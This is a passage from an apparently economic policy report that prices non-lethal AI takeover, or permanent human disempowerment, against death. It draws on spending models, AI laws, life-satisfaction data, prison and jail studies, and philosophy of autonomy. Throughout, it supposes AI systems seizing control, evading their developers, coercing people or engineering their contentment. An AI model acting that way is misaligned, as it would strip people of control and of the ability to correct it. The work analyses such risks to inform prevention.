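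The omission could matter for the part of the package that deals with AI. The estimated cost of AI safety and governance is up to $10 billion over the decade, while most of the package's money goes on protection against pandemics. Suppose the AI spending also lowered the chance of a non-lethal takeover by 0.01 percentage points, a figure invented for illustration. That would prevent 33,000 expected cases of disempowerment among Americans. With a λ of 0.3 and the same VSL and discounting, the benefit would be about $35 billion. The AI spending would pay for itself at any λ above about 0.09, even if it saved no lives.

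The 5-billion-death threshold can also exclude the more harmful of two outcomes. The smallest event that qualifies as a global catastrophe kills five people in nine, while a takeover would disempower everyone. If λ were above 0.56, a takeover that killed nobody would do more harm to living people than a catastrophe that killed 5 billion and left the rest unharmed. A coerced takeover might well be that bad, but it would not qualify as a global catastrophe if nobody died.

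### A spending model with one way to lose

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, leaves no room for survivors. In this model a typical person divides each year's income between consumption and reducing a single risk, which either kills everyone after about ten years or never returns. The best share of income to spend, s, satisfies

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × risk × value of life.

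Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is about 180 years of consumption ($10 million divided by average annual consumption of $56,000). If effectiveness is 0.01 and the risk is 1%, multiplying all three gives 1.8%, so Americans should spend nearly 2% of GDP a year to reduce the risk.

That sketch is deliberately cautious. In the full model, the effectiveness of additional spending depends on how much people already spend. The baseline assumes that spending can remove at most half of a 1% risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Jones then finds that optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. This falls to 8.3% if either the risk is 0.5% or a life is worth $5 million.

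The two results match because the answer depends on risk multiplied by the value of what would be lost. An analyst can therefore include non-lethal takeover by multiplying the model's value of life by f + (1 − f)λ. With the earlier example of 0.65, the optimum is about 11% of GDP, compared with 8.3% when only the deaths are counted and 15.8% when everyone is treated as dead.

That correction assumes that the 1% covers both kinds of takeover. If it covers extinction alone, and non-lethal takeover is a further 1% risk that the same spending would reduce equally well, the optimum rises to about 19% at a λ of 0.3. Jones cites AI Impacts medians of 5% and 10% but uses only 1%, and calls this range of risks "relatively conservative". Even if four-fifths of a 5% risk were non-lethal, the lethal part would still be 1%, although the survey's general question has no ten-year limit. Jones therefore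 probably undercounts the risk by leaving out non-lethal takeover, which should be counted in addition to extinction.

The model is less favourable to spending on prevention when a takeover would kill nobody. With all the other baseline assumptions unchanged, people should spend nothing unless the weight λ exceeded about 0.24, because below that even the first dollar of prevention would cost more than it was worth. The threshold halves if the risk doubles, so a 5% chance of a non-lethal takeover would justify some spending at any λ above about 0.05.

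In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones, Chevalier (2025) questions whether losing everyone is as bad as the sum of losing each person. The United States has spent roughly $3 billion, on a generous estimate, to halve the danger from asteroids. Chevalier calculates that this spending makes sense if the government values each American life at about $0.75 million, a tenth of the comparable figure in Jones's model. With a value that low, Jones's baseline would justify no spending, even to reduce the risk of extinction.

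People may care about a shared catastrophe even when little is spent on preventing it. Chevalier cites a 2023 Pew poll in which only 9% of American adults thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. Spending may be low because the public finds tiny probabilities hard to judge and because each country hopes another will pay. Both problems would probably be worse for a non-lethal takeover, since voters would have to judge how bad the outcome was as well as how likely.

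### Takeover as doom or as abundance

Growiec and Prettner do include survivors in their definitions. They describe AI's future as a series of four uncertain steps. AI that can do every economically valuable job better than people may arrive, with probability p₁. It may take over the important decisions (p₂), and its goals may then conflict with human welfare from the start (p₃). If its goals are good at first, it may still be impossible to correct when they later go wrong (p₄). The probability of doom is

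p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

They define doom as "human extinction or permanent disempowerment", but in their calculations they set the value of life to zero once doom occurs, just as they do for death. This gives permanent disempowerment a λ of 1, regardless of how people live afterwards.

The two routes to doom also differ in timing. AI with bad goals from the start kills everyone immediately. In some calculations, AI that starts with good goals but cannot be corrected causes extinction after 50 years. People have permanently lost control during those years, but the model includes rapidly rising consumption for them and no loss from losing control.

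Growiec and Prettner call the outcome "cornucopia" when the AI has good goals and can adjust them. Here too, the takeover is irreversible and humans cannot interfere with the AI's decisions. Growiec and Prettner argue that the largest gains in growth require this, because slow human decision-makers would hold the economy back. In their model this future is always better than one in which people stay in charge, so λ is below zero. In this report's terms, it is a very generous comfortable takeover.

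The same paper therefore makes both errors. It counts disempowerment as equivalent to death if the AI has bad goals and ignores it if the AI has good ones, because the model measures only consumption and survival. Growiec and Prettner discuss how people might suffer from losing their agency and purpose under AI rule, but their model includes that danger only as a rising chance of extinction.

How much this matters depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value. In the main example, presented as realistic, AI raises annual growth from 1.75% to 30%. A planner who discounts the future at 3% a year would then accept takeover only if the chance of immediate extinction were below 0.28%. If misaligned AI instead left everyone alive with 70% of the welfare they would have had under human control, the acceptable chance would rise to about 0.9%. The planner would still reject most of the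 risks that experts describe.

The error in the cornucopia case is more serious. A tolerance of 0.28% means that cornucopia is worth only about 0.28% more than continued human control, because extra wealth soon adds almost nothing to welfare in this example. If people valued keeping control at even 0.3% of everything else in their lives, they would reject a perfectly benevolent takeover. If welfare instead rises with the logarithm of consumption, the planner would accept a 45% risk of extinction, and control would have to be worth almost half of the welfare available in cornucopia to change the decision. Growiec and Prettner add up welfare over an endless future, so their numbers are not strictly present-generation estimates. However, at a 3% discount rate, about 70% of the weight on a steady stream of welfare falls in the first 40 years.

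### Thresholds in law and company policy

Legislators and AI companies also set thresholds for which outcomes require special precautions, and most are based on casualties and financial losses. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires the largest AI developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, defined as the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The law includes an AI system evading its developer's control, but only if this could lead to harm on that scale. Developers must also report a loss of control that causes death or bodily injury.

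The version of the RAISE Act that New York legislators passed in 2025 set a similar threshold of 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damages. Later amendments brought the act closer to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company uses to decide which models need stronger safeguards, sets a much higher threshold. Its April 2025 version defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

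A non-lethal takeover could still meet these tests incidentally, through property losses. An AI system that seized bank accounts, factories and power stations would cause more than $1 billion in such losses almost at once. Gradual disempowerment might never meet the tests, because nobody steals anything, the economy may grow, and there is no single incident to report.

These thresholds are not estimates of value. They are based on harms that a regulator can count, for practical reasons. The exchange rates they imply between deaths and dollars differ widely, which shows how little they have to do with prices. California's threshold equates one death or serious injury with $20 million of property damage. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study in which 272 experts rated AI risks over three rounds, gives more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial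 losses as examples of catastrophe, or $100,000 a death. If regulators priced a loss of control as they price deaths, it would easily exceed the dollar thresholds. At a λ of only 0.001 and a VSL of $10 million, the permanent disempowerment of 330 million Americans would be a loss of $3.3 trillion.

The expert study may also have had a criterion for catastrophe that does not depend on deaths or money. According to IDM, its definition included civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, which would cover a coerced takeover and arguably a comfortable one. The experts gave each of five risks, including power centralisation, more than a 10% chance of causing catastrophe by 2030, even with practical safeguards. Power centralisation is a broader category than AI takeover, since people can also use AI to concentrate power in their own hands.

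The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, comes closest to treating loss of control as a harm in itself. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to assess their most advanced models for four kinds of risk, including humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. They have to consider this risk even if they expect no deaths. But the code leaves it to companies to propose how much risk is acceptable, and it gives no way to weigh a loss of control against deaths or costs. It also deals mainly with control over individual models. A society could keep the power to shut down any one system but depend on so many of them that it could no longer change course.

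## Material welfare and life satisfaction after a takeover

An analyst can estimate part of λ with existing methods. People who lose control to AI might also become richer or poorer, healthier or sicker, and more or less satisfied with their lives, and economists already price such changes. These prices probably cover most of the harm in a poor takeover and much of the harm in a coerced one. In a comfortable takeover, they may well add up to a gain.

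### Richer or poorer for good

Jones's value of life, 180 years of consumption, makes a year of life worth 4.5 times a year's consumption if it is spread over about 40 years. If today's consumption, about $56,000 a head, counts as 1 and η is again 2, the matching utility function is

u(c) = 5.5 − 1/c.

A year of life at today's consumption scores 4.5, and death scores 0. Permanently halving consumption lowers the score by 1, to 3.5, so λ is 1 ÷ 4.5, or about 0.22. (Martin and Pindyck's multiple of 7 gave 0.14 for the same fall, because the more life is worth relative to consumption, the smaller any loss of consumption is relative to death.) Doubling consumption raises the score to 5, which gives a λ of about −0.11. Even unlimited wealth cannot lift the score above 5.5, because 1/c never drops below zero, so λ cannot go below about −0.22.

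Suppose *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* is right that survivors of a takeover would live well, and the woman in Lyon can have any material thing she wants. Because of this limit, she is still worse off overall on this function if the other things she has lost were worth more than 22% of her life's value.

The limit depends heavily on η, however. HM Treasury's *The Green Book 2026* (2026), the British government's manual for appraising public spending, uses 1.3, citing a review of international evidence. For any η other than 1, the general formula is

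λ = [c^(1−η) − 1] ÷ [4.5 × (η − 1)],

and when η is 1, utility rises with the logarithm of consumption.

| Consumption compared with today | λ if η = 2 | λ if η = 1.3 | λ if η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.22 | 1.08 | 0.67 |
| 25% | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 50% | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.15 |
| Double | −0.11 | −0.14 | −0.15 |
| Tenfold | −0.20 | −0.37 | −0.51 |
| Unlimited | −0.22 | −0.74 | No limit |

The choice of η hardly matters for a halving or doubling of consumption, but it matters a great deal for the claim that wealth cannot make up for lost control. With the British value, abundance could in principle offset losses worth up to 74% of life's value. With logarithmic utility it could offset any loss, although offsetting one as bad as death would take about 90 times today's consumption.

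The method works worst for a takeover that leaves people poor. Bare subsistence might mean 5% of average American consumption, or $2,800 a year, and estimates of λ at that level range from 0.67 to more than 4. With η at 2, the utility function gives life a negative value when consumption falls below 18% of today's American average, or about $10,200 a year. That threshold is about twice the one implied by Martin and Pindyck's figures. An analyst who applied the function to the whole world would count a subsistence farmer's death as a benefit.

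This happens because VSL studies measure how much people value staying alive, and having a little more money, at roughly their present income. They don't measure how people value life on $2,800 a year. Economists choose the shape of the curve for simplicity, and far from today's consumption the result depends almost entirely on that choice. The formula is reasonable for moderate gains and losses. For destitution, the behavior of poor people is better evidence. Nearly all of them choose to go on living, so λ for material loss alone should usually stay below 1.

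### What a point of satisfaction is worth

A second approach uses surveys that ask people how satisfied they are with their lives on a scale from 0 to 10. A WELLBY is one point on that scale for one person for one year. Frijters and Krekel (2022), who helped develop the measure, claim that it captures "(almost) everything" important to people, including the joy and status that health measures miss. If so, it should also reflect a loss of control, at least to the extent that people mind it.

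HM Treasury's *Wellbeing guidance for appraisal* (2021) values a WELLBY at £13,000 in 2019 prices, the rounded midpoint of two estimates. The lower estimate, about £10,000, divides the £70,158 that the government will pay for a QALY by seven, because healthy people report a satisfaction of about 8 and the guidance assumes that life at 1 is no better than death. The higher estimate, about £16,000, comes from the extra income it takes to raise satisfaction by one point. Parkes, a wellbeing researcher at the London School of Economics, proposes a version for children, and a briefing on that work puts the adult value at £15,920 in 2024 prices. When an MP asked about updating the guidance in June 2026, the Chancellor announced no revision (Hansard, *Green Book Wellbeing Guidance*, 2026).

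Suppose a takeover lowers someone's life satisfaction by two points for 40 years. At £13,000 per point per year, the loss is £26,000 a year, or £1.04 million in total. HM Treasury discounts effects on life and health at 1.5% a year, which reduces the total to about £780,000.

To turn this into a λ, the analyst needs the loss from death on the same scale. Average life satisfaction in the UK was 7.5 in early 2026, according to ONS's *Beyond GDP insights, UK headline measures of National Well-being* (2026). If a score of 1 is as bad as death, dying loses a person 6.5 points a year, and a two-point fall has a λ of 2 ÷ 6.5, or 0.31. The price of a WELLBY and the discount rate cancel out. Dividing the £780,000 by an American VSL would give a much lower figure, but only because British officials put a lower price on death as well.

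The zero point is less certain. One small British survey found that people became indifferent between living and dying at a satisfaction of about 2, which would raise λ to 0.36. HM Treasury set the zero point at 1, partly because far more people report a satisfaction of 2 or below than take their own lives.

The guidance also links satisfaction to income, which provides a check on the consumption figures. Satisfaction changes by 1.96 times the change in the logarithm of income, so halving someone's income lowers their satisfaction by 1.36 points. This gives a λ of 0.21, almost the same as the 0.22 from the utility function. A fall to 5% of today's income lowers satisfaction by 5.9 points, which would leave an average Briton at 1.6, just above the level that the guidance treats as being as bad as death. The λ is then 0.90, which is more believable for the poor takeover than 4.22, though it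 also relies on applying a formula far outside the range of the data.

Poor health would be part of that loss. British people who describe their health as very bad report an average satisfaction of about 5, three points lower than healthy people report. An analyst should not add this drop in satisfaction to a separate loss of QALYs, because satisfaction already reflects health.

If a comfortable takeover doubled incomes, life satisfaction would rise by 1.36 points. Unemployment lowers it by about 0.46 points beyond the effect of lost wages, so someone whose income doubled but who had no job would still gain 0.9 points, giving a λ of −0.14. Both estimates come from settings where most other people's lives stay the same. HM Treasury warns that its income figure does not account for people comparing themselves with others, so a general rise in wealth would probably raise satisfaction by less.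 Losing a job may also lower satisfaction less when nobody else has one.

The monetary value of a large change in life satisfaction depends on whether people are paying or being paid. Under an alternative formula in the guidance, a person would give up 64% of their income to avoid a two-point fall, but would need a 177% increase in income to accept it. For a four-point fall, they would give up 87% or need a 670% increase.

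The two-point fall is an invented figure. Wellbeing valuation relies on surveys of people who have already experienced the event being valued, and HM Treasury considers the method less suitable when no such data exist. Nobody has lived through an AI takeover, so the best available evidence comes from people who have suffered other lasting losses.

### Getting used to a lasting loss

How long the loss lasts matters as much as its size. If the two-point loss shrank to one point after five years, the discounted total would drop from £780,000 to about £450,000 and λ from 0.31 to 0.18. If the loss disappeared entirely after five years, the total would be about £124,000 and λ would be 0.05.

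*Hedonic Adaptation and the Set Point for Subjective Well-Being* describes how psychologists long assumed that people adapt quickly and completely to almost anything, until long-running surveys in the 2000s challenged the idea. In *Adaptation and the Set-Point Model of Subjective Well-Being*, the psychologist Richard Lucas reviews those surveys and finds some adaptation, but also lasting changes in well-being after divorce, widowhood, unemployment and disability. People also differ considerably in how far they recover.

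In two national panels, researchers tracked 679 and 272 people from several years before they became disabled to several years after. Wellbeing fell by 0.4 to 1.27 standard deviations, roughly 0.7 to 2.3 points on a ten-point scale, and recovered little. A later analysis of one of the same panels, with a different statistical model, found considerable adaptation. Kohler and Vanhoutte (2025), in *Temporary Setback or Lasting Challenge?*, followed more than 3,500 older Europeans before and after they first had difficulty with a basic task such as dressing. They found substantial declines in mood, in life satisfaction and on a scale that includes people's sense of control and autonomy.

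A loss in one part of life usually lowers people's overall life satisfaction by less than it lowers their satisfaction with that part. *Chronic disease onset and wellbeing development* reports that when people became ill, their satisfaction with their health fell by 0.38 points, while their satisfaction with life fell by 0.18 and then rose slightly. People who lost political control might likewise be very dissatisfied with how the world was run but only a little less satisfied with their own lives.

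Prison is the closest analogy to a coerced takeover. Mutz and Müller (2023), in *Health decline in prison and the effects of sporting activity*, surveyed 568 men in the 12 prisons for adult men in the German state of Hesse. On a scale from 1 to 10, the men rated their current life satisfaction at 3.94 on average and recalled 6.92 before prison. Converted to a 0 to 10 scale, the fall is about 3.3 points, which gives a λ of 0.5 to 0.6 depending on the starting level. The length of the sentence made no significant difference.

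This is weak evidence about any one prisoner's experience over time. Only 34% of the men invited took part, and they may have remembered their earlier lives as better than they were. Other studies that Mutz and Müller cite find that distress peaks in the first weeks or months of a long sentence and then eases. *Changes in health-related quality of life following imprisonment in 92 women in England* found that mental wellbeing improved over the first three months, though the women were in poor health to begin with. *Life satisfaction of patients in forensic psychiatry departments* reports moderate or high satisfaction among some patients held for long periods in secure psychiatric units, and links this to social support and good relations with staff.

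The strictness of confinement may matter too. *Physical activity and sedentary behavior profiles among prisoners in an open prison* compares satisfaction of 5.81 in a German open prison with 6.72 in the general population. That gap is less than a third of the fall in Hesse, but this may be partly because open prisons take less troubled inmates. None of these studies can isolate the loss of freedom, since prisoners also lose their families, belongings and safety. People under a coerced takeover might keep some of those things, but unlike most prisoners they would have no release date.

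Recovery in survey answers may also be partly an illusion. Fabian (2021) argues in *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data* that people change what the numbers mean as their lives change. Tongans who won a visa lottery and moved to New Zealand earned much more than before, but placed themselves no higher on a ladder from poor to rich than those who lost and stayed behind. They did, however, place their own former lives 0.75 rungs lower. In two surveys, of 278 and 1,050 people, Fabian found that many respondents said their lives were improving while giving the same score each year.

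After a takeover, this could work in the opposite direction. Someone might answer 7 before it and 7 again ten years later, but mean "good, for a life under AI rule" the second time. Answers could also depend on whether the survey reminds people of the takeover. Fabian cites a finding that people report lower satisfaction if the interviewer asks about politics first.

### Is contentment enough?

Suppose people did adapt, and honest surveys ten years after a comfortable takeover put average satisfaction at 8. Hedonists hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain, so if the answers reflected how people felt, a hedonist would conclude that the takeover had not harmed them. Many philosophers disagree, for two main reasons.

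In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick imagines a machine that can give you any experiences you like. You would float in a tank, believing that you were writing a great novel or making a friend, and you would not remember choosing the machine. Nozick expected most people to refuse because they want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not just feel as if they are. If they are right to refuse, something besides experience matters to how well a life goes.

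Hedonists reply that people may dislike giving up the life they know. The philosopher Felipe De Brigard tested this by telling students that they were already in an experience machine and asking whether they wanted to leave. When he said nothing about their real lives, about half chose to stay. When he told them that they were really in a maximum-security prison, most chose to stay. The results suggest that attachment to the status quo partly explains why people usually refuse to enter the machine. But if experience were all that mattered to people, nearly everyone with a pleasant simulated life should have stayed.

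This dispute matters less for cost-benefit analysis than for ethics, because willingness to pay measures what people want, whether or not it makes them happier. If someone would give up a fifth of their income to stay out of the machine, the analysis counts that sum even if hedonists are right about what is good for them.

A bigger problem is that a comfortable takeover need not involve any illusion. The woman in Lyon has real friends and real medicine, and she knows who is in charge. A better comparison is Nozick's "result machine", which would bring about in the real world any result a person wanted. He thought people would still object to having a machine live their lives for them. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that AI systems could avoid this by leaving people worthwhile problems to solve for themselves. That would meet much of Nozick's objection in private life,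 but people still could not take on any problem that required changing how the world is run.

Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum worry that people in bad conditions learn to want less. Sen cites a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine. Nearly half of the widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with under 3% of the widows, who were a particularly deprived group. Nussbaum, in *Women and Human Development* (2000), describes women in India who accepted lower pay or violence at home as a normal part of life. Both argue for judging how people are doing by what they are able to do and be, and Nussbaum's list of essential capabilities includes political participation. On this view, people could be content after a takeover because they had given up wanting more.

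All preferences adapt to circumstances, so adaptation alone does not discredit them. Someone who moves to a new city for work and comes to love it has not made a mistake, and an official needs a good reason to overrule people's own view of their lives. Such a reason is easier to find when people had no alternative, or when whoever produced their contentment also benefits from it. AI systems that managed news, entertainment and education would have the means, and perhaps the motive, to make people content. People's reports of satisfaction would then be poor evidence that nothing valuable had been lost.

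Present-generation accounting can partly avoid the problem of adaptation, because the people whose losses it counts are alive now and have not yet adapted. An analyst can ask what they would pay today to avoid a takeover. But people are bad at predicting how they will feel, and many would probably overestimate how miserable they would be. They should see the evidence on adaptation before they answer, so that they can correct these predictions. The evidence should not replace their judgement of what matters, because someone can fully expect to be content under AI rule and still be willing to pay to prevent it without making a factual mistake.

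Life satisfaction therefore gives a usable estimate of how a takeover would feel. In the poor and coerced cases, how it feels may account for most of λ. In the comfortable case, life satisfaction would probably put λ at zero or below, and only a hedonist can accept that as a complete estimate of λ.

### Lives worse than death

Most coerced takeovers would probably not be worse than death. The prisoners in Hesse reported life satisfaction well above the 1 or 2 at which people seem to become indifferent between living and dying. A takeover would have to combine confinement with something worse, such as constant pain, terror or long isolation, before most people would prefer to be dead.

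The standard measures handle such lives badly. Satisfaction scores stop at 0, so the largest λ they can give an average Briton is 7.5 ÷ 6.5, or 1.15. QALY weights can be negative, and the long-used British weights for the EQ-5D health questionnaire go down to about −0.59, which would allow a λ of 1.59. Both limits reflect where researchers ended the scale and which illnesses they asked about, not how bad life could become. HM Treasury notes that very little is known about people at the bottom of either scale, and that survey respondents found such lives hard to imagine.

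Even a small chance of such an outcome can change the average. Suppose that nine in ten coerced takeovers have a λ of 0.5 and that the tenth has a λ of 3, meaning that each year is twice as bad as an ordinary year is good. The average is then 0.75, which is 50% higher than in the typical case. These numbers are invented, and no survey could supply better ones at present. An analyst should report the contribution from such outcomes separately, so that readers can see how much of the total it makes up.

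How bad the worst outcomes are also depends on how long people live. Death normally limits how much a person can suffer, but AI systems that closely controlled daily life could keep people alive against their will, and better medicine would then prolong their suffering.

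## The value of running one's own life

Someone who expected to be content under AI rule might still pay to prevent it, partly to keep her personal autonomy. Personal autonomy is a person's control over her own life, including where she lives, whom she lives with and what she does all day. It is separate from her share in governing society, since she could lose that share and keep every private choice. Autonomy isn't sold on any market, but experimenters, defendants and governments have put prices on something close to it. Those prices, converted into λ, range from under 0.02 to more than 1, mostly because they are prices for different things.

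### Options, choice and security

A person needs three things to run her own life, any of which she can lose while keeping the others: options worth having, the right to choose among them, and security against anyone who might take that choice away.

In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz imagines a man who has fallen into a pit with enough food to live on. He can decide when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear, and nobody interferes with him. He has the right to choose but no options that matter. A woman whose parents pick her husband lacks that right, even if they pick the man she would have picked.

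Security is harder to see, because a person can lose it without anything happening to her. Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) uses the case of a slave whose kindly master lets him work, travel and marry as he pleases. The slave has options and chooses among them, but only with the master's permission, which the master could withdraw at any time. This is potential domination in Bales's sense. Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody has the power to interfere in a person's choices at will. A citizen under good laws is free in this sense even though the laws restrict her, because she and her fellow citizens can hold the lawmakers to account.

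Domination can also change how a slave behaves, because he has good reason to flatter his master, guess at his master's moods and keep unwelcome opinions to himself. AI systems that did not respond to flattery might not have this effect on people, though people could hardly be sure what behavior the systems favored.

Other philosophers think security is a matter of probability. Matthew Kramer describes a giant who is strong enough to rule the neighbourhood but wants only to live alone in the hills. Kramer argues that the giant takes away almost none of his neighbours' freedom, because he will almost certainly leave them alone. By Pettit's definition, the neighbours depend on the giant's temperament just as the slave depends on the master's.

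This disagreement affects the estimate of λ. Suppose, for illustration, that a comfortable takeover has a 2% chance of turning coercive early in a person's life, and that a coerced takeover has a λ of 0.5. On Kramer's view, the lost security adds 2% × 0.5, or 0.01, to the λ of the comfortable takeover, and would add nothing if the AI were perfectly reliable. On Pettit's view, it adds 0.01 plus whatever people would pay not to live at another's mercy, which they might pay even if the AI were perfectly reliable.

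The woman in Lyon keeps the right to choose in daily life, and with money, health and free time she may have more options than before, although she cannot become a minister or run a laboratory that sets its own direction. She certainly loses security, because no court or army could stop the AI systems if they decided to move her out of her flat. People in the poor takeover lose security and most of their options, so their right to choose is worth about as much to them as it is to the man in the pit. People in a coerced takeover lose their security, their options and the right to choose.

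### Is choosing worth anything in itself?

Much of this harm already shows up as lower welfare. People without options tend to be poor or bored, and people whom others order about tend to be unhappy, so estimates based on consumption and life satisfaction pick up a good part of it. The harder question is whether autonomy is worth anything more once an analyst has counted those effects. One argument that it is has four steps:

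1. Two lives could match in everything a person has and feels, and differ only in who made the choices.
2. Many people would prefer the life in which they chose for themselves, and would give something up to have it.
3. They need not be mistaken about the consequences, because the consequences are the same.
4. Cost-benefit analysis counts what people would give up for something, unless they are mistaken about the facts.

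If all four hold, an analyst should count autonomy on top of its effects.

Critics usually object to the second step. They say that people value choosing as a means to good results and do not really accept the stipulation that the results are identical. John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) values choice both as a means and for its own sake. Mill argues that free choice is a means to good results because people usually know their own wants and circumstances better than anyone else does. He also argues that a person's own way of arranging his life is the best one because it is his own, even where it is not the best in itself.

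The critic can explain the preference without Mill's second argument. When other people are ignorant or self-interested, it is sensible to dislike having them choose for you, and people keep this dislike even when a philosopher tells them to suppose it unnecessary. AI systems that knew what suited each person would remove the reason for the dislike, but it would linger like a fear of harmless spiders. People also often hand over choices gladly, as when they let a surgeon decide how to operate or a pension fund pick their shares.

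That last point is weaker than it seems, because people can usually sack the surgeon or the fund, but after a takeover they could no longer take a decision back. The rest of the objection is serious, though it applies mainly to the comfortable takeover. If autonomy is only a means, losing it still does harm wherever the results get worse, as they do in the poor and coerced cases, and the ordinary welfare measures should include that harm.

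### What people pay to decide for themselves

An experiment can test the second step by keeping the results fixed and varying only who decides. *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) reports such an experiment. A participant could keep the decision about a risky project or pass it to a partner. Whoever decided could make the project more likely to succeed by putting in more effort, at a cost. The participant stated the minimum effort she would require from her partner to hand over the decision. At that level, keeping the decision and giving it up should be equally attractive to her.

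The experimenters then presented the same odds and payoffs as plain lotteries with no decision attached, one for keeping the decision and one for handing it over, and measured the sure sum of money each lottery was worth to each participant. If she had cared only about money and risk, the two sums would match. If the lottery for handing over was worth more, she had demanded a bonus to give up the decision, and the difference measures how much she valued deciding in itself. The large majority of participants put a positive value on it.

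Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), in *The Control Premium*, gave participants a simpler choice between betting that they would answer a quiz question correctly and betting that a partner would answer one correctly. Participants separately estimated how likely each answer was to be right. Based on those estimates, they would have bet on themselves in 56.4% of the decisions if they had cared only about money. They did so in 64.9%. The average participant gave up between 8% and 15% of expected earnings from the bets to stay in control of them.

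Asking people to estimate their chances matters because people overrate themselves. An earlier draft of *The Control Premium* found that participants were 20% more likely to choose to control their own payoff than imaginary money-maximisers who judged everyone's chances accurately. Overconfidence explains some of that difference, but 34% of it can be explained only by a preference for control.

Related experiments bear more directly on life with AI. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* describes a 2014 study by Neri and Rommeswinkel in which people preferred that others not be able to affect their payoff. This is the closest laboratory equivalent of Pettit's idea of security. The paper also describes a 2016 study by Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey in which people were unwilling to use algorithms that predicted outcomes far better than they could, unless they could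 have a small effect on the predictions. If a small say is enough to satisfy people, AI systems could easily offer one, and people might not care whether it changed anything important.

The control premium can give us a λ if we assume that people would give up the same share of their total consumption, for life, to keep making their own choices. On the utility function used earlier for an η of 2, an 8% cut in consumption lowers a year's score by 0.087, and a 15% cut lowers it by 0.176. Dividing by 4.5, the score for a year at today's consumption, gives a λ of about 0.02 to 0.04. This is well below the 0.12 at which the $400 billion programme broke even for Americans alone, but above the 0.013 at which it broke even when the analyst counted everyone in the world.

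Extrapolating from a quiz to a whole life is a huge step, and it could overstate or understate the value of control. Participants were playing for small sums, and some may have paid for the fun of backing themselves. They might also have paid the same dollar or two to control a bet a hundred times as large, in which case the premium would be a negligible share of anyone's income. But they gave up control of only one bet and still ran the rest of their lives. Someone who faced losing the choice of career, home and spouse might well offer more than 15%.

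### Jail as a yardstick

Jail takes away far more than a bet does, and many more people have experienced it. *Pretrial Detention and the Value of Liberty*, by Stevenson and Mayson, asked people to compare time in jail with being the victim of a crime. American courts may hold a person before trial if the public's interest in safety outweighs her interest in liberty, and the two law professors wanted to know how much liberty is worth in that comparison.

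Respondents first listed what would be hard about jail and about being a victim. They then chose between, for example, a month in jail and a burglary. If they chose the month, the next choice was between a year in jail and the burglary. After a few such choices, they said how much time in jail would be exactly as bad as the crime. The median answers were one day for a burglary, three days for a robbery and a month for a serious assault. In UVA Law's podcast episode about the work, *Common Law S4 Ep 7*, Stevenson said that basically nobody would spend more than a year in jail to avoid a burglary.

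The method, which Stevenson and Mayson call relative harm valuation, has two advantages here. First, respondents compare one harm with another, so their answers do not depend on how rich they are. λ is the same kind of comparison, with death in place of a crime. Second, respondents answer about themselves. Stevenson explained on the podcast that if the survey had asked about sending "George" to jail, respondents would have assumed that George had done something bad and cared less about him. Asking people about themselves is right for pricing a takeover, because the aim is to learn what they would pay to protect their own freedom.

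The answers do not seem to depend on whether respondents know what jail is like. Nearly a third had spent time in jail or had a loved one who had, and that group's medians were almost identical to the overall ones, according to The Appeal's *Virtually No One is Dangerous Enough to Justify Jail*, a summary by Stevenson and Mayson. Bambauer and Roth (2021) found the same aversion in a parallel survey, which they used to judge which criminal sentences are out of proportion to the harm of the crime. According to Inquest's *Choosing Freedom*, which all four researchers wrote, women in the parallel survey were more willing than men to suffer a physical attack to avoid prison, while Stevenson and Mayson found no significant difference between the sexes. *Choosing Freedom* also mentions studies in which many people would rather be the victim of various crimes than undergo a police stop, a false accusation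 or an involuntary hospital stay.

Calculating λ from these answers requires a value for the assault. On the road-safety scale, a minor injury counts as 0.003 of a death and a moderate one as 0.047. Suppose, cautiously, that a serious assault is only as bad as a minor injury. A month in jail then counts as 0.003 of a death. If each of the 480 months in forty years were as bad as the first, λ for a life in jail would be 480 × 0.003, or 1.44. With the weight for a moderate injury, λ would be more than 20.

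Those results would mean that prisoners serving life sentences are much worse off than the dead, and few prisoners behave as if they believed that. The mistake is to multiply the harm of the first month in jail by 480, because that month includes the shock of arrest, fear of an unfamiliar place, and perhaps the loss of a job and a flat, not all of which recur every month. If all the harm of the first month happened only once, a life in jail would have a λ of only 0.003. The survey cannot show where the true value lies between these extremes, because its questions did not cover sentences of decades.

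### What defendants pay

Defendants sometimes buy their freedom by posting bail. Abrams and Rohlfs (2011), in *Optimal Bail and the Value of Freedom*, used data from a randomised bail experiment in Philadelphia to estimate how much that freedom was worth to defendants. They found that the typical defendant would pay roughly $1,000 for 90 days of freedom, or about $11 a day.

This is hard to reconcile with the survey. If a month in jail is as bad as a serious assault, and a defendant would pay only about $330 to avoid the month, then $330 should also be enough to compensate someone for a serious assault, which hardly anyone would accept.

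The gap probably exists mainly because defendants have little money. The Bail Project (2025), a group that campaigns against cash bail, writes that most Americans lack the savings to cover a $1,000 emergency and that roughly a third cannot find even $400. A bail bond typically costs 10% of the bail, and some people who can afford the fee have no co-signer or collateral. Someone who has $300 cannot show by paying that she values three months of freedom at $10,000.

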